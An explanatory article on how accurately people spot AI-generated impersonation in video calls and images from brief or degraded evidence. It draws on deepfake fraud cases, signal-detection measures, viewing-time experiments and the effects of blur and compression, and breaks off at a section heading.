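# Human verification of AI-generated impersonation from brief or poor-quality evidence

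## What people judge when they check for an impersonator

Verifying a person by sight or sound means deciding from an image, video or call whether they are who they appear to be. Finance clerks, border officers and grandparents all do this, mostly without thinking of it as a task. Impersonators once relied on lookalikes, disguises or a talent for mimicry, much of which software can now replace. AI-generated impersonation uses synthetic or altered images, video or audio to present someone as a particular real person, or to present an invented person as real.

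The person checking often gets only a glimpse, meaning a look or listen limited in duration, detail or attention, and so misses some of the evidence in the original. Their accuracy depends on viewing time, image quality, how well they know the face, how good the fake is, and how rare fakes are among the things they see. People who must approve an AI system's work after a hurried or partial look may face similar limits, but that claim needs separate evidence.

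### A staged meeting

In May 2026 the Singapore police disclosed that a man had sent at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) to fraudsters after a Zoom meeting with what appeared to be the country's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes* (2026), the scam began with a WhatsApp message that showed the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. The victim also received an email from an address at Proton, a public email service, asking for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. The email came with a letter of guarantee that promised repayment within 15 business days and bore what looked like the prime minister's signature. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and then received an invitation to the call.

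Investigators later obtained footage of the meeting, which the Singapore Police Force described in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The call seemed to include the prime minister, the president, another Singaporean minister, the central bank, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates and private-sector participants such as BlackRock. The supposed officials gave a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz. The hosts introduced the victim as one of the private-sector guests, and the fake prime minister acknowledged his attendance in closing remarks. Afterwards, someone posing as a lawyer contacted him separately and persuaded him to make the transfers.

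The police did not say how long the call lasted, but it must have been far longer than a few seconds, given everything on the programme. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) contrasts this "entire fabricated summit" with a 15-second clip. So the victim probably had enough time, but the evidence was poor and he had much else to think about while he watched it.

The Singapore Police Force listed three signs that the footage was fake: the speech did not match the speakers' lips, all of it came through one account no matter who appeared to be talking, and the background was distorted, with a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the foreground. These signs were probably easier to spot for the police, who had a recording and already knew the meeting was a fraud, than for the victim, who was taking part in the meeting and had a briefing to follow. He learned the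 truth on 14 May, when he felt that something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, as Mothership reported in *Scammers told victim to attend Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026).

A similar fraud had already taken place in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering company, joined a video conference with several apparent colleagues. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that fraudsters had impersonated everyone else on the call, using video and audio of the real people found on YouTube. The company lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Here too, the employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office. Both victims reached the real people through another channel, which is the principle behind call-back checks.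 The published accounts of the two cases do not mention anyone spotting the fake during the call.

### Identity and authenticity

Someone on such a call has to make two judgements that are easily confused. An identity judgement is a decision about whether two images or voices belong to the same person, or whether this is the person one knows. An authenticity judgement is a decision about whether an image, video or voice is a genuine recording or a generated or altered one.

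The Singapore meeting shows how much the answers to the identity and authenticity questions can differ. The police inferred from the mismatched lips that the fraudsters had laid false speech over pre-recorded video of the speakers. If that is right, a viewer who thought "that is Lawrence Wong's face" may well have been correct, at least for some of the footage, but this protected nobody because the video was not authentic. A good fake of a known person works in the same way. Its maker tries to reproduce the features by which people recognise the target, so the better the fake, the more confidently a viewer will identify that person. A viewer who treats recognition as proof has not considered whether the video is authentic.

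Knowing someone for a long time does not necessarily help with that second question. Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, recalls a friend of several decades who posted a deepfake of himself (the popular word for a convincing AI-made fake of a person) beside a real recording. Palmer, who has covered cybersecurity for years, could not tell which was which. One person's experience with one pair of videos is weak evidence of how often people fail. Still, Palmer knew that one of the two was fake and could compare it with the real one, advantages that a person on a video call does not have.

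The opposite also occurs, when a genuine voice belongs to the wrong person. In *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges in November 2026 over an alleged $129 million fraud ("super intelligence" is the prosecutors' term for AI). According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the defendants allegedly emailed company accounting departments in the chief executive's name, then arranged calls in which they used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image. The fake executive would then refer the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom one of the group would also impersonate. One defendant allegedly worked from a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call".

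Palmer notes that prosecutors did not specify whether the group made deepfakes of the lawyers or simply posed as them over the phone. If a man read the script in his own voice, no test for synthetic audio could have caught him, because the audio was authentic. Only an identity check would have caught him, but the employee had probably never heard the real lawyer speak. The alleged fraud would then have called for an authenticity check on the chief executive and an identity check on the lawyer.

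Fakes come in several kinds, and a single call may combine them. In a face swap, software puts the target's face into existing or live footage but keeps the original performer's head, body and movements. Reenactment starts from a picture or video of the target and changes the expression or mouth to match another person's performance or a new soundtrack. In fully generated video, a model produces the whole scene from a written description or a few reference images. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The Singapore victim paid even though the lips in the footage were out of step with the sound, and the fake seems in part to have been cruder than a competent reenactment.

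### The ways a glimpse can be thin

Checkers look for artefacts, the visible or audible traces of the process that made a fake. A glimpse may not reveal these traces or the features needed to recognise a person.

The view may end before the revealing moment, and accuracy depends on viewing time. The face may be small, as when it occupies one of a dozen tiles on a laptop screen. Poor focus, movement and distance can blur it, and a mask, a hand, a virtual background or a tight crop can hide part of it. Compression, which discards detail so that a recording will fit through a network connection, removes fine texture and adds blocks and smears that a viewer may mistake for artefacts of AI generation. The viewer may also be distracted by taking notes, worrying about the request or trying to impress the caller.

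Audio evidence can be brief or poor too. A voicemail may last four seconds, a phone line discards part of the voice, and traffic noise can cover a word. A phone call also hides the caller's face, so the listener can't check whether a cloned voice matches it.

Rushed or distracted viewing calls for a different remedy than a poor recording. Someone who missed evidence because they looked too briefly or were distracted may find it by watching the recording again. Replaying the clip won't help if the camera never captured the detail or compression removed it.

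### Measuring how well people judge

Cases like these show that people can fail to spot a fake, but not how often they do. Police hear mostly about fakes that worked, and nobody reports a genuine call. The New York defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but even a full list of the victims would not give a detection rate, because many employees presumably deleted the first email and never heard a cloned voice. Measuring the rate requires an experiment in which people judge a known mixture of fake and genuine items.

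Suppose a viewer watches 100 clips, 50 fake and 50 genuine, and labels each one. The viewer labels 35 of the fake clips and 10 of the genuine clips as fake. The hit rate is the share of fake clips labeled fake, here 35/50 or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips labeled fake, here 10/50 or 20%. Overall, the viewer is right on 75 of the 100 clips.

Two further measures separate the viewer's ability from the viewer's habits. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well an observer separates fake from genuine regardless of any leaning:

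d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37

A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the observer's leaning towards one answer:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½(0.52 − 0.84) = 0.16

Positive values mean a leaning towards "genuine", so this viewer leans slightly that way.

The formulas assume that each clip arouses some degree of suspicion in the viewer, who says "fake" whenever that suspicion passes a certain threshold. Fakes arouse more suspicion on average than genuine clips do, but the two sets overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each set, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is how far the viewer's threshold is from the midpoint between them. Real judgements may not fit equal bell curves exactly, which is a reason to report the two rates as well as d′.

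Now let three other people watch the same 100 clips. One is more suspicious, one calls everything fake, and one calls everything genuine.

| Viewer | Fakes called fake (of 50) | Genuine clips called fake (of 50) | Accuracy on fakes alone | Accuracy on all clips | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original viewer | 35 | 10 | 70% | 75% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| More suspicious viewer | 42 | 18 | 84% | 74% | 1.35 | −0.32 |
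| Calls everything fake | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 0 | −2.33 |
| Calls everything genuine | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 2.33 |

(Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z. For the last two viewers the table uses a common repair, which adds half a response to each count and one to each total.)

On fakes alone, the person who calls everything fake gets a perfect score without needing to watch anything. The more suspicious viewer also appears to beat the original one, by 84% to 70%, but their d′ is practically the same. The suspicious viewer is readier to call a recording fake, which adds 7 hits and 8 false alarms. A claim that people "detect 84% of deepfakes" therefore means very little unless we also know how often the same people reject genuine recordings. Training that only makes people warier can greatly raise the detection rate without improving their skill. The person who calls everything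 genuine is close to how most of us treat an ordinary call from a colleague.

The last measure, the likelihood ratio, shows how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. Multiplying the prior odds, which are the odds of a fake before the evidence, by this ratio gives the new odds. The original viewer says "fake" to 70% of fakes and 20% of genuine clips, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The test has equal numbers of each, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the new odds are 3.5 to 1. This matches the counts, since 35 of the 45 clips this viewer called fake were fake and 10 were genuine.

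A single sign can be treated the same way. Suppose that lips and speech are out of sync in 30 of the 50 fakes but only 6 of the 50 genuine clips. The mismatch then has a ratio of 5. If a bad connection raises the genuine figure to 24, the ratio drops to 1.25 and the sign becomes nearly useless, even though the fakes are no better. The ratios for every sign on a list can't simply be multiplied, because some signs share a cause. In Singapore, the mismatched lips and the single audio account probably both came from the false soundtrack, so together they were weaker evidence than two independent signs would have been.

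A caller's request can be evidence of impersonation regardless of how the picture looks. The Singapore Police Force states that the country's officials will never ask anyone to transfer money by email, phone or video call. If officials keep to that rule, a request for money would almost never occur in a genuine call but would be routine in a fraudulent one, so it has a far larger likelihood ratio than a distorted background could have. The victim had received such a request by email before the meeting began.

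## How accuracy grows with viewing time

People generally judge a picture more accurately when they look at it for longer, but each extra second helps less than the one before, and with some fakes extra time doesn't help at all. How soon the improvement stops depends partly on how the visual system handles a short look and partly on how much usable evidence the picture contains. Nearly all the relevant experiments ask people whether still pictures, mostly of strangers, are authentic, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge an acquaintance on a video call.

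### What happens in a short look

The early visual system adds up light over a short period, roughly as a camera does while its shutter is open. Within that period, a flash can be half as bright and just as visible if it lasts twice as long. This rule, which dates from 1885, is Bloch's law:

I × d = constant, as long as d does not exceed the critical duration

Here I is the intensity a viewer needs to see the flash, and d is how long the flash lasts. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, put the critical duration at about 80 to 100 milliseconds for many stimuli. Beyond that duration, the intensity needed falls more slowly as the flash gets longer, or stops falling.

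Something similar holds for recognising a shape. Ketz, Bach and Heinrich (2026), in *Landolt C acuity follows Bloch's Law for short-duration flashes*, asked 19 people to find the gap in a ring, a standard eye-test symbol, at 25 combinations of brightness and duration. In the four dimmer sets of flashes, which lasted up to 128 ms, acuity depended almost entirely on the total amount of light, and trading brightness for time changed it by less than one line on an eye chart. In the set with the most light, where displays ran to 512 ms, the long, dim displays beat the short, bright ones by about two lines, so longer viewing helped in some way beyond letting in more light.

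Bloch's law may explain why brief flaws in a video are hard to see. At 30 frames a second, each frame lasts 33 ms. If the visual system sums light over 100 ms, a faint artefact confined to one frame needs about three times the contrast of one that lasts three frames to be seen. This extrapolates from flashes of light, and real video is more complex.

Viewers also grasp the general content of a picture very quickly. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for how realistic generated images look, cites research showing that people need about 150 ms to interpret an image and 120 ms to respond to a face. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), Krishna, Gordon and colleagues showed online workers a stream of pictures at 100 ms each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a dog. Individual workers missed some dogs and pressed late, but by modelling the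 delays and combining the key presses of five workers, the researchers matched the 97% precision of three workers who spent about 1.7 seconds on each picture.

This first pass works best when the viewer has a simple question ready. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people watching for one target picture reacted to it with 75% accuracy at 125 ms per image. When people had to recognise the concepts in the pictures at that speed, accuracy was only 10%. Checking whether an image contains a face is a simple task, but checking whether an earring hangs from the earlobe or merges with it is probably harder.

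The brain keeps processing a picture briefly after it disappears, unless another picture replaces it. A pattern shown immediately afterwards in the same place, called a mask, cuts this processing short. Zhou and colleagues masked every image with four distorted textures shown for 30 ms each, whereas Ketz and colleagues left masks out because they would have made the ring harder to recognise. An unmasked display of 100 ms therefore gives the viewer more than 100 ms of useful processing, so exposure times from masked and unmasked experiments aren't directly comparable. On a real screen, the next post in a feed or a cut to another speaker may act as a mask.

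Details take longer because sharp vision covers only a small area around the point of gaze. The eyes typically jump to a new spot three or four times a second, so a one-second look samples only a few places. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tracked eye movements and found that viewers looked mostly at the nose region, whatever kind of real or fake face they were judging. Looking there helps viewers take in the whole face but makes it hard to check details such as an ear or the hairline.

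### Adding up the evidence

Psychologists often explain the benefit of time with an accumulation model, in which the viewer collects noisy pieces of evidence and adds them up. The best-known version is the diffusion model, which Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, reviewed and tested in three experiments. A running total, X, drifts towards one answer while noise pushes it about:

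dX = v dt + s dW

In each short interval dt, the total moves by v dt on average. The drift rate v represents the quality of the evidence. It is positive if the evidence favours "fake", negative if it favours "genuine", and close to zero if the picture is ambiguous. The term s dW is random noise of strength s. The viewer decides when the total reaches either of two boundaries, one for each answer. A cautious viewer, who wants a lot of evidence, has boundaries that are far apart, and a viewer with a prior leaning starts closer to one boundary. If the picture disappears before the total reaches a boundary, the viewer gives the answer for whichever side the total is on.

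The growth of accuracy follows from a short calculation. Suppose each sample of evidence is higher by δ on average for a fake than for a genuine picture, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. After n independent samples, the totals for fakes and genuine pictures differ by nδ on average. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only to σ√n. Sensitivity is the difference divided by the noise:

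d′ = nδ / (σ√n) = (δ/σ)√n

If the viewer takes samples at a steady rate, d′ grows with the square root of time. A viewer with a d′ of 0.5 after one sample has a d′ of 1 after four samples and 2 after sixteen.

Longer viewing improves people's accuracy only up to a point. In *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation*, Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues (2015) had six observers judge whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting up or down in displays lasting between 150 ms and 4.8 seconds. Performance at first improved at close to the square root of viewing time, then levelled off somewhere between 300 and 870 ms, depending on the observer and the condition. It levelled off even though the observers had practised for thousands of trials and the longer displays contained more evidence. Tsetsos and colleagues suggest that early evidence may leak away, or that observers reach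 a decision boundary and stop deciding while the dots are still moving, which someone watching them would be unable to see.

In other tasks, people are more accurate when they look for longer. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, 13 people compared the fluctuating brightness of disks and were right 72.9% of the time after one second, 76.7% after two and 79.6% after three. If sensitivity had grown from its one-second level with the square root of viewing time, accuracy would have reached about 85% after three seconds.

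Accuracy can rise with viewing time even when viewers do not combine evidence over time. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated a viewer who waits for one sufficiently strong piece of evidence and ignores the rest, and another who takes a single sample at a random moment. Both improved with time and then levelled off, because a longer display makes it less likely that the viewer finds nothing and has to guess. People may catch fakes by waiting for one strong clue, since a sixth finger is enough to identify a fake however natural the rest of the picture looks.

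A still picture also breaks the assumption of independent samples. When a viewer looks again at the same smooth cheek, the noise in the viewer's own visual system will differ from the first look, but the cheek will not. Suppose the noise has a part that changes with every look, σ_look, and a part that is fixed in the picture, σ_picture. Averaging over n looks reduces only the changing part:

d′ = δ / √(σ_picture² + σ_look²/n)

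If δ and both kinds of noise equal 1, d′ is 0.71 after one look, 0.89 after four and 0.97 after sixteen, and it never exceeds 1 however many looks are added. Sixteen looks improve sensitivity by about a third in this example, but would quadruple it if each look provided independent evidence.

### Resource limits and data limits

In 1975, the psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow named these two obstacles resource limits and data limits. More time, attention or effort would lift a resource limit on accuracy, such as the one created by the noise that changes from look to look in the formula above. A data limit comes from what the evidence contains, such as the noise fixed in the picture, and no extra time or effort lifts it.

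A viewer often reaches the resource limit first and the data limit later, after checking the whole picture. An experimenter can look for this change by plotting accuracy against time, because the curve flattens at the data limit. The curve also flattens when a viewer makes up their mind and stops looking, so a flat curve is not conclusive.

### A large experiment with random viewing times

The best evidence on how viewing time affects the detection of generated images comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). Most recent image generators use diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise and are unrelated to the diffusion model of decisions. The researchers ran a public website where anyone could test their skill, and collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people. The results on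 viewing time come from the main phase, between February and June 2024, in which 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers.

The test set consisted of 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look fake at first glance. All showed people, in portraits, full-figure shots, posed groups or candid groups. Each participant first judged five images without a time limit. For each image after that, the website randomly chose a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. A message announced the limit, and the participant clicked to start the countdown. After every answer, the website showed whether it was right.

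Kamali and colleagues dropped participants who failed to recognise an obvious fake, along with the 2% of answers in which people said they had seen the image before. They also dropped the 68 fakes and 4 real photographs that more than 90% of viewers got right. Because the researchers removed these easy images and had picked the fakes for realism, the percentages come from a harder test than a random sample of 2024's generated images would have been.

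With one second to look, participants correctly identified 72% of both the generated and the real images. With five seconds, they correctly identified 77% of each. Accuracy on real photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on generated images rose to 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20. Removing the time limit brought no clear further gain. Because images and viewing times were assigned at random, differences between the viewers or the images cannot easily explain the improvement.

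The table shows d′ calculated from these pooled percentages, alongside the values expected if d′ grew with the square root of viewing time from the one-second result. It uses a constant false alarm rate of 23% after five seconds, in line with the levelling-off that Kamali and colleagues describe.

| Viewing time | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | d′ with square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
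| 1 second | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 2.61 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 23% | 1.58 | 3.69 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 23% | 1.65 | 5.21 |

Between 1 and 20 seconds, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.7, with more than half of the gain coming between 1 and 5 seconds. If d′ had grown with the square root of viewing time, it would have reached about 5.2 at 20 seconds, and an unbiased viewer would have gotten more than 99% of the images right.

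This comparison is rough. Pooling the answers mixes sharp viewers with careless ones and obvious fakes with convincing ones, which can make d′ seem to grow more slowly than it does for a particular person and image. The display times are also only the maximum time viewers had to look, and some probably decided well before the picture disappeared. Even so, the gap is so wide that it would be unreasonable to expect twenty times the viewing time to give anything like 4.5 times the sensitivity.

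Accuracy rose far more on some images than on average. Kamali and colleagues show three fakes that most people took for real after one second but recognised after 20. Accuracy rose from 38% to 65% on one, from 44% to 82% on another and from 27% to 70% on the third. The researchers chose these three to make the point, so they aren't typical, but they are still hard to explain with the simplest accumulation model. Under a constant drift towards "genuine", more time should have made people surer that the images were real. A general rise in suspicion doesn't explain the gains well either, because false alarms fell over the same range of viewing times. It is more likely that people looked at a new part of the image and found a sign there that it was fake.

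Finding an artefact is partly a matter of search. Suppose a picture has twelve places worth checking, one of them contains the flaw, and the viewer checks three places a second without repeating any. The viewer has a 25% chance of finding the flaw within one second and is certain to find it within four. More time after that does not help, and no amount of time helps if the picture has no visible flaw.

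Among the harder images, accuracy improved most for what Kamali and colleagues call functional implausibilities, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on these rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points each for anatomical flaws and stylistic ones such as waxy skin. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, where a hurried viewer doesn't look, and noticing them may require knowing how the object works.

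Most frames of a video call show little besides a head, shoulders and a background, so a viewer has fewer places to check. Participants correctly identified 72.7% of generated portraits and 77.2% of generated full-figure images. Accuracy on candid groups was only 73.4%, so it did not rise steadily with complexity.

Some fakes seem to have been beyond most viewers however long they looked. Viewers did no better than guessing on 43% of the generated images at one second and on 17% at 20 seconds, and the figure was still 17% with unlimited time. (Kamali and colleagues describe these images as below chance in one place and as consistent with guessing in another; the second description fits better with an average accuracy of 72%.) For those images the limit looks like a data limit, at least for ordinary visitors to a website, though an expert who knew where to look might still have found something.

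Feedback after each answer probably taught participants to recognize some patterns in the generated images, so people without that practice may do worse. Participants also knew they were taking a test. The images came from 2024 models, so the percentages are probably more out of date than the shape of the curve.

### Looks of a second or less

Kamali and colleagues showed images for at least one second, which is long by the standards of vision research. Zhao and colleagues tested shorter displays in a study they presented at the 2025 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. Their 38 participants judged 112 face images as real or fake at six durations, from 16.67 ms (a single refresh of an ordinary computer screen) to one second. The fakes included face swaps and faces generated by Stable Diffusion and StyleGAN, a slightly older generator known for realistic portraits.

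Even at 16.67 ms, participants were right about more than 83% of the real faces and the Stable Diffusion faces. So people can spot some fakes before they have time to move their eyes. But the real faces came partly from collections of posed facial expressions, which tend to look distinctive, so participants may have been telling collections apart as much as telling real from fake. The published abstract also doesn't mention a visual mask after each face. If there was none, participants had longer than 16.67 ms to process each face.

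Participants recognised only about 20% of the face swaps and 7% of the StyleGAN faces. More time helped with the swaps, perhaps because a swap leaves local traces that a viewer can find by looking in the right place. Accuracy on the StyleGAN faces fell with more time. Unless participants called fewer than 7% of the real faces fake, they could not tell StyleGAN faces from real ones. The StyleGAN results are consistent with a data limit, but only within the first second of viewing. The functional flaws in Kamali and colleagues' images took much longer to find, and StyleGAN faces may have similar flaws.

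Earlier, in 2019, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how much time people need. One version of HYPE used an adaptive staircase, a standard method in perception research. Evaluators first saw an image for 500 ms and judged whether it was real. The exposure then became shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, within a range of 100 to 1,000 ms. The staircase was designed to settle at the exposure where the evaluator was right about 75% of the time. Each evaluator completed three rounds of 150 images, and the score was the most frequent exposure time in each round, averaged over the rounds. A better generator should score higher, since its images should take longer to recognise as fake.

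The generators ranked as expected. Two early ones scored close to the minimum of 100 ms, which means people could tell at once that their images were fake. StyleGAN scored 439 ms with faces 64 pixels across and 363 ms with faces 1,024 pixels across.

These scores should be read with caution because the other version of HYPE, in which different evaluators judged the images with no time limit, produced conflicting results. Those evaluators got 50.7% of the small StyleGAN faces and their real counterparts wrong, which is what guessing would produce. They called 38% of the fakes (hits) and 39% of the real faces (false alarms) fake, for a d′ of about zero. If people cannot tell the images apart with unlimited time, 439 ms cannot be the time they need to do it. Practice may account for part of the conflict, because the timed evaluators learned after each of their 450 answers whether they had been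 right. The method may account for another part, since a staircase produces a number even if the viewer has no threshold. The two versions agree better on the large faces, which untimed evaluators got wrong only 27.6% of the time, so people could distinguish those fakes from real faces.

Those untimed evaluators also did far better on StyleGAN faces than Zhao and colleagues' participants. The evaluators had passed a qualifying test, knew that exactly half the images were fake and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Such differences between experiments can easily outweigh the effect of a few hundred milliseconds of viewing time.

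### When viewers choose their own time

Many online tests let people answer whenever they like and record how long they took. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran such a test with 165 users over 233 sessions of 20 images each. The 120 images of men and women were a mix of real pictures and the most convincing results from Midjourney's version 7. Users were right 53.8% of the time, with 51.8% on the fakes and 55.8% on the real pictures (a d′ of about 0.2). They took an average of 7.3 seconds per image.

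Kamali and colleagues' participants did much better than that with one second of viewing. Pavão used a newer generator, so the fakes may have been better. But Pavão also kept only the most realistic of several attempts at each picture, and the real photographs came from a different source, so the two studies don't measure how much generators have improved.

Pavão found that slower answers were more often correct, and that users with high scores tended to take longer over a session. Pavão concludes from this that careful inspection improves performance, and that people need more than ten seconds to do meaningfully better than chance. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the extra time caused the higher accuracy.

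Suppose half of all answers come from hurried users who take 4 seconds and are right 50% of the time, and the other half from practised users who take 12 seconds and are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that neither group's accuracy depends on how long they take. Slow answers would then be ten percentage points more accurate than fast ones, which would look like an effect of time but would come from a difference in skill or motivation. Making the hurried users wait 12 seconds would not improve their accuracy.

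Differences in difficulty between images can hide a real benefit of viewing time. People judge an obvious fake quickly and correctly, but they look longer at a difficult one and may still be fooled. Stine and colleagues note that people who choose when to answer usually take longest on the hardest items, which makes slow answers look worse. In the accumulation model, caution and weak evidence both lengthen a decision, but caution makes it more accurate and weak evidence makes it less accurate. Response time alone therefore can't show which of the two made an answer slow.

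Pavão's figure of about 15 seconds is the point where the curves for correct and incorrect answers cross. If each curve shows the distribution of response times within its own group, they cross where accuracy equals the overall average of 54%, not where people begin to beat chance.

Pavão may still be right that patient inspection helps, and Kamali and colleagues' results make this plausible for images that contain detectable signs of AI generation. To measure the benefit for this newer set, an experimenter would have to assign viewing times at random and test each image at several durations.

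## What blur, compression and distance remove

Extra viewing time helps only if the picture still contains the evidence. Distance, a small image and video compression all remove evidence, starting with the finest detail. People recognise a familiar face mostly from its coarse structure, while many artefacts are small, so a bad connection might hide the signs of a fake but leave the face recognisable. Experiments only partly support this, because some artefacts are large enough to remain visible in a poor picture.

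### Coarse and fine detail

Any picture can be described mathematically as a sum of striped patterns that fade smoothly between light and dark. Broad stripes carry the general layout of light and shade, and narrow ones carry edges, hairs and skin texture. Spatial frequency is the number of cycles (one light stripe and one dark) that fit into a given space. For faces, it is convenient to count cycles per face, from top to bottom.

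The eye has its own limit, which depends on how large something looks. Loftus and Harley (2005), in *Why is it easier to identify someone close than far away?*, put it at roughly 30 cycles per degree of visual angle for recognising faces. An adult face spans about one degree at 43 feet (13 metres), so a viewer there can see patterns of up to 30 cycles per face. At twice the distance the face looks half as tall, and the limit halves:

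f = 30 × 43 / D

Here f is the finest visible pattern in cycles per face, and D is the distance in feet. The table applies the formula to a face 23 cm tall. Its last column gives the height, in pixels, at which a digital picture of a face has the same limit, since showing one cycle takes at least two pixels.

| Distance | Finest visible pattern | Smallest visible detail | Equivalent digital face |
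|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m (43 ft) | 30 cycles per face | 0.8 cm | 60 pixels tall |
| 52 m (172 ft) | 7.5 cycles per face | 3 cm | 15 pixels tall |
| 131 m (430 ft) | 3 cycles per face | 8 cm | 6 pixels tall |

Loftus and Harley tested whether distance does anything to a face beyond this filtering. In one experiment, 24 people looked at a shrunken face on a far screen and chose which of 41 blurred versions on a near screen contained the same amount of information. In three others, people tried to name celebrities whose pictures gradually became either larger or sharper. Shrinking a face was equivalent to blurring it by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. The limit was about 42 cycles per degree when people matched the blur and between 25 and 31 when they named celebrities.

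People named 75% of the celebrities at a simulated distance of 34 feet (10 metres) and 25% at 77 feet (23 metres). The equivalent blurred pictures contained no detail finer than 39 and 14 cycles per face, respectively. These figures are for well-known faces and don't measure how well people can remember a stranger and pick them out later.

The research grew out of a murder trial in Fairbanks, Alaska, where a witness claimed to have recognised the attackers from about 450 feet (137 metres). The jury believed him. Four jurors later confirmed that they had paced out a distance during a break to test whether they could recognise each other. But the jurors knew one another and knew who had walked away, while the witness did not know the attackers. Someone who joins a call expecting to see the chief executive is in the jurors' position, because they already know the person and whom to expect.

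### How a digital picture loses detail

Downsampling shrinks a picture by merging neighbouring pixels, which removes every pattern too fine for the pixels that remain. If a laptop screen 1,920 pixels wide shows a meeting in rows of four tiles, each tile is at most 480 by 270 pixels, and a face that fills half the tile's height is 135 pixels tall. Each cycle of light and dark needs at least two pixels, so the face can carry no more than 67 cycles. A seam 2 mm wide at the edge of a swapped face is about a hundredth of the face's height, so showing it takes around 100 cycles, or 200 pixels. Enlarging the tile does not restore the seam, and sharpening software fills in missing detail only by estimating it.

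A small tile also hides the low resolution of faces made by some software. For one experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) made a deepfake with a program that produces faces only 256 pixels square, then pasted the result into a larger video. A face like that may look softer than the collar and hair around it when it fills a screen, but not in a tile where the whole head is 135 pixels tall, because the collar and hair are then just as soft.

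Video compression removes detail less evenly. An encoder, the software that compresses the video, typically cuts each frame into blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most roughly for the fine ones because viewers are least likely to miss them. Many faint patterns round to zero and disappear, while a strong edge, such as the outline of glasses, may survive. The encoder also saves data by copying parts of earlier frames and storing only the changes. On a bad connection it rounds more roughly, so a small lip movement may smear or vanish.

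Heavy compression also adds detail that was never there. In 1973, Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz published experiments on recognising faces from pictures divided into large uniform squares, including a now famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln. Up close, the portrait looks like a patchwork because the sharp borders between the squares add fine detail that masks the coarse structure of the face. Blur or distance removes the borders but leaves that structure, so the face becomes recognisable again. *Face in blocks*, an online demonstration of the effect, lets the viewer add a little blur to make Lincoln reappear.

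Leaning back or squinting can make the caller on a blocky video call easier to recognise, but the video's authenticity becomes harder to judge because the extra blur hides any small artefacts of AI generation that survived the compression.

### Whether the fake disappears before the face

The argument that a poor channel protects the impersonator assumes that identity survives in coarser patterns than the artefacts do, and there is good evidence that it often can. Loftus and Harley cite a review of experiments which found that the most useful patterns for identifying a face lie at around 11 to 20 cycles per face. People can even recognise a familiar face from its tiny reflection in the eye of someone in a photograph.

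A face needs to be about 40 pixels tall to carry 20 cycles under the two-pixel rule, and about 200 pixels tall to show the 2 mm seam. Between those heights, a viewer could recognise the face but not see the seam. The face in the meeting tile is well inside this range. The boundaries are approximate, since real cameras blur detail gradually and compression may remove the seam even from a much larger picture.

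Many artefacts are coarser than this, though. The backpack strap that merged into a jacket in Kamali and colleagues' images would be visible in quite a small picture, and a sixth finger might be too. The police in Singapore noticed a half-hidden logo in the background and lips that did not match the speech. Lip mismatch depends on timing, so a low frame rate may hide it better than a low resolution would. A bad connection therefore does little to hide a crude fake, but it could make a fairly good fake as hard to spot as an excellent one.

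A full test would ask people to judge both identity and authenticity for the same fakes at several levels of quality. The experiments below tested only authenticity.

### Face size and blur in 2,000 videos

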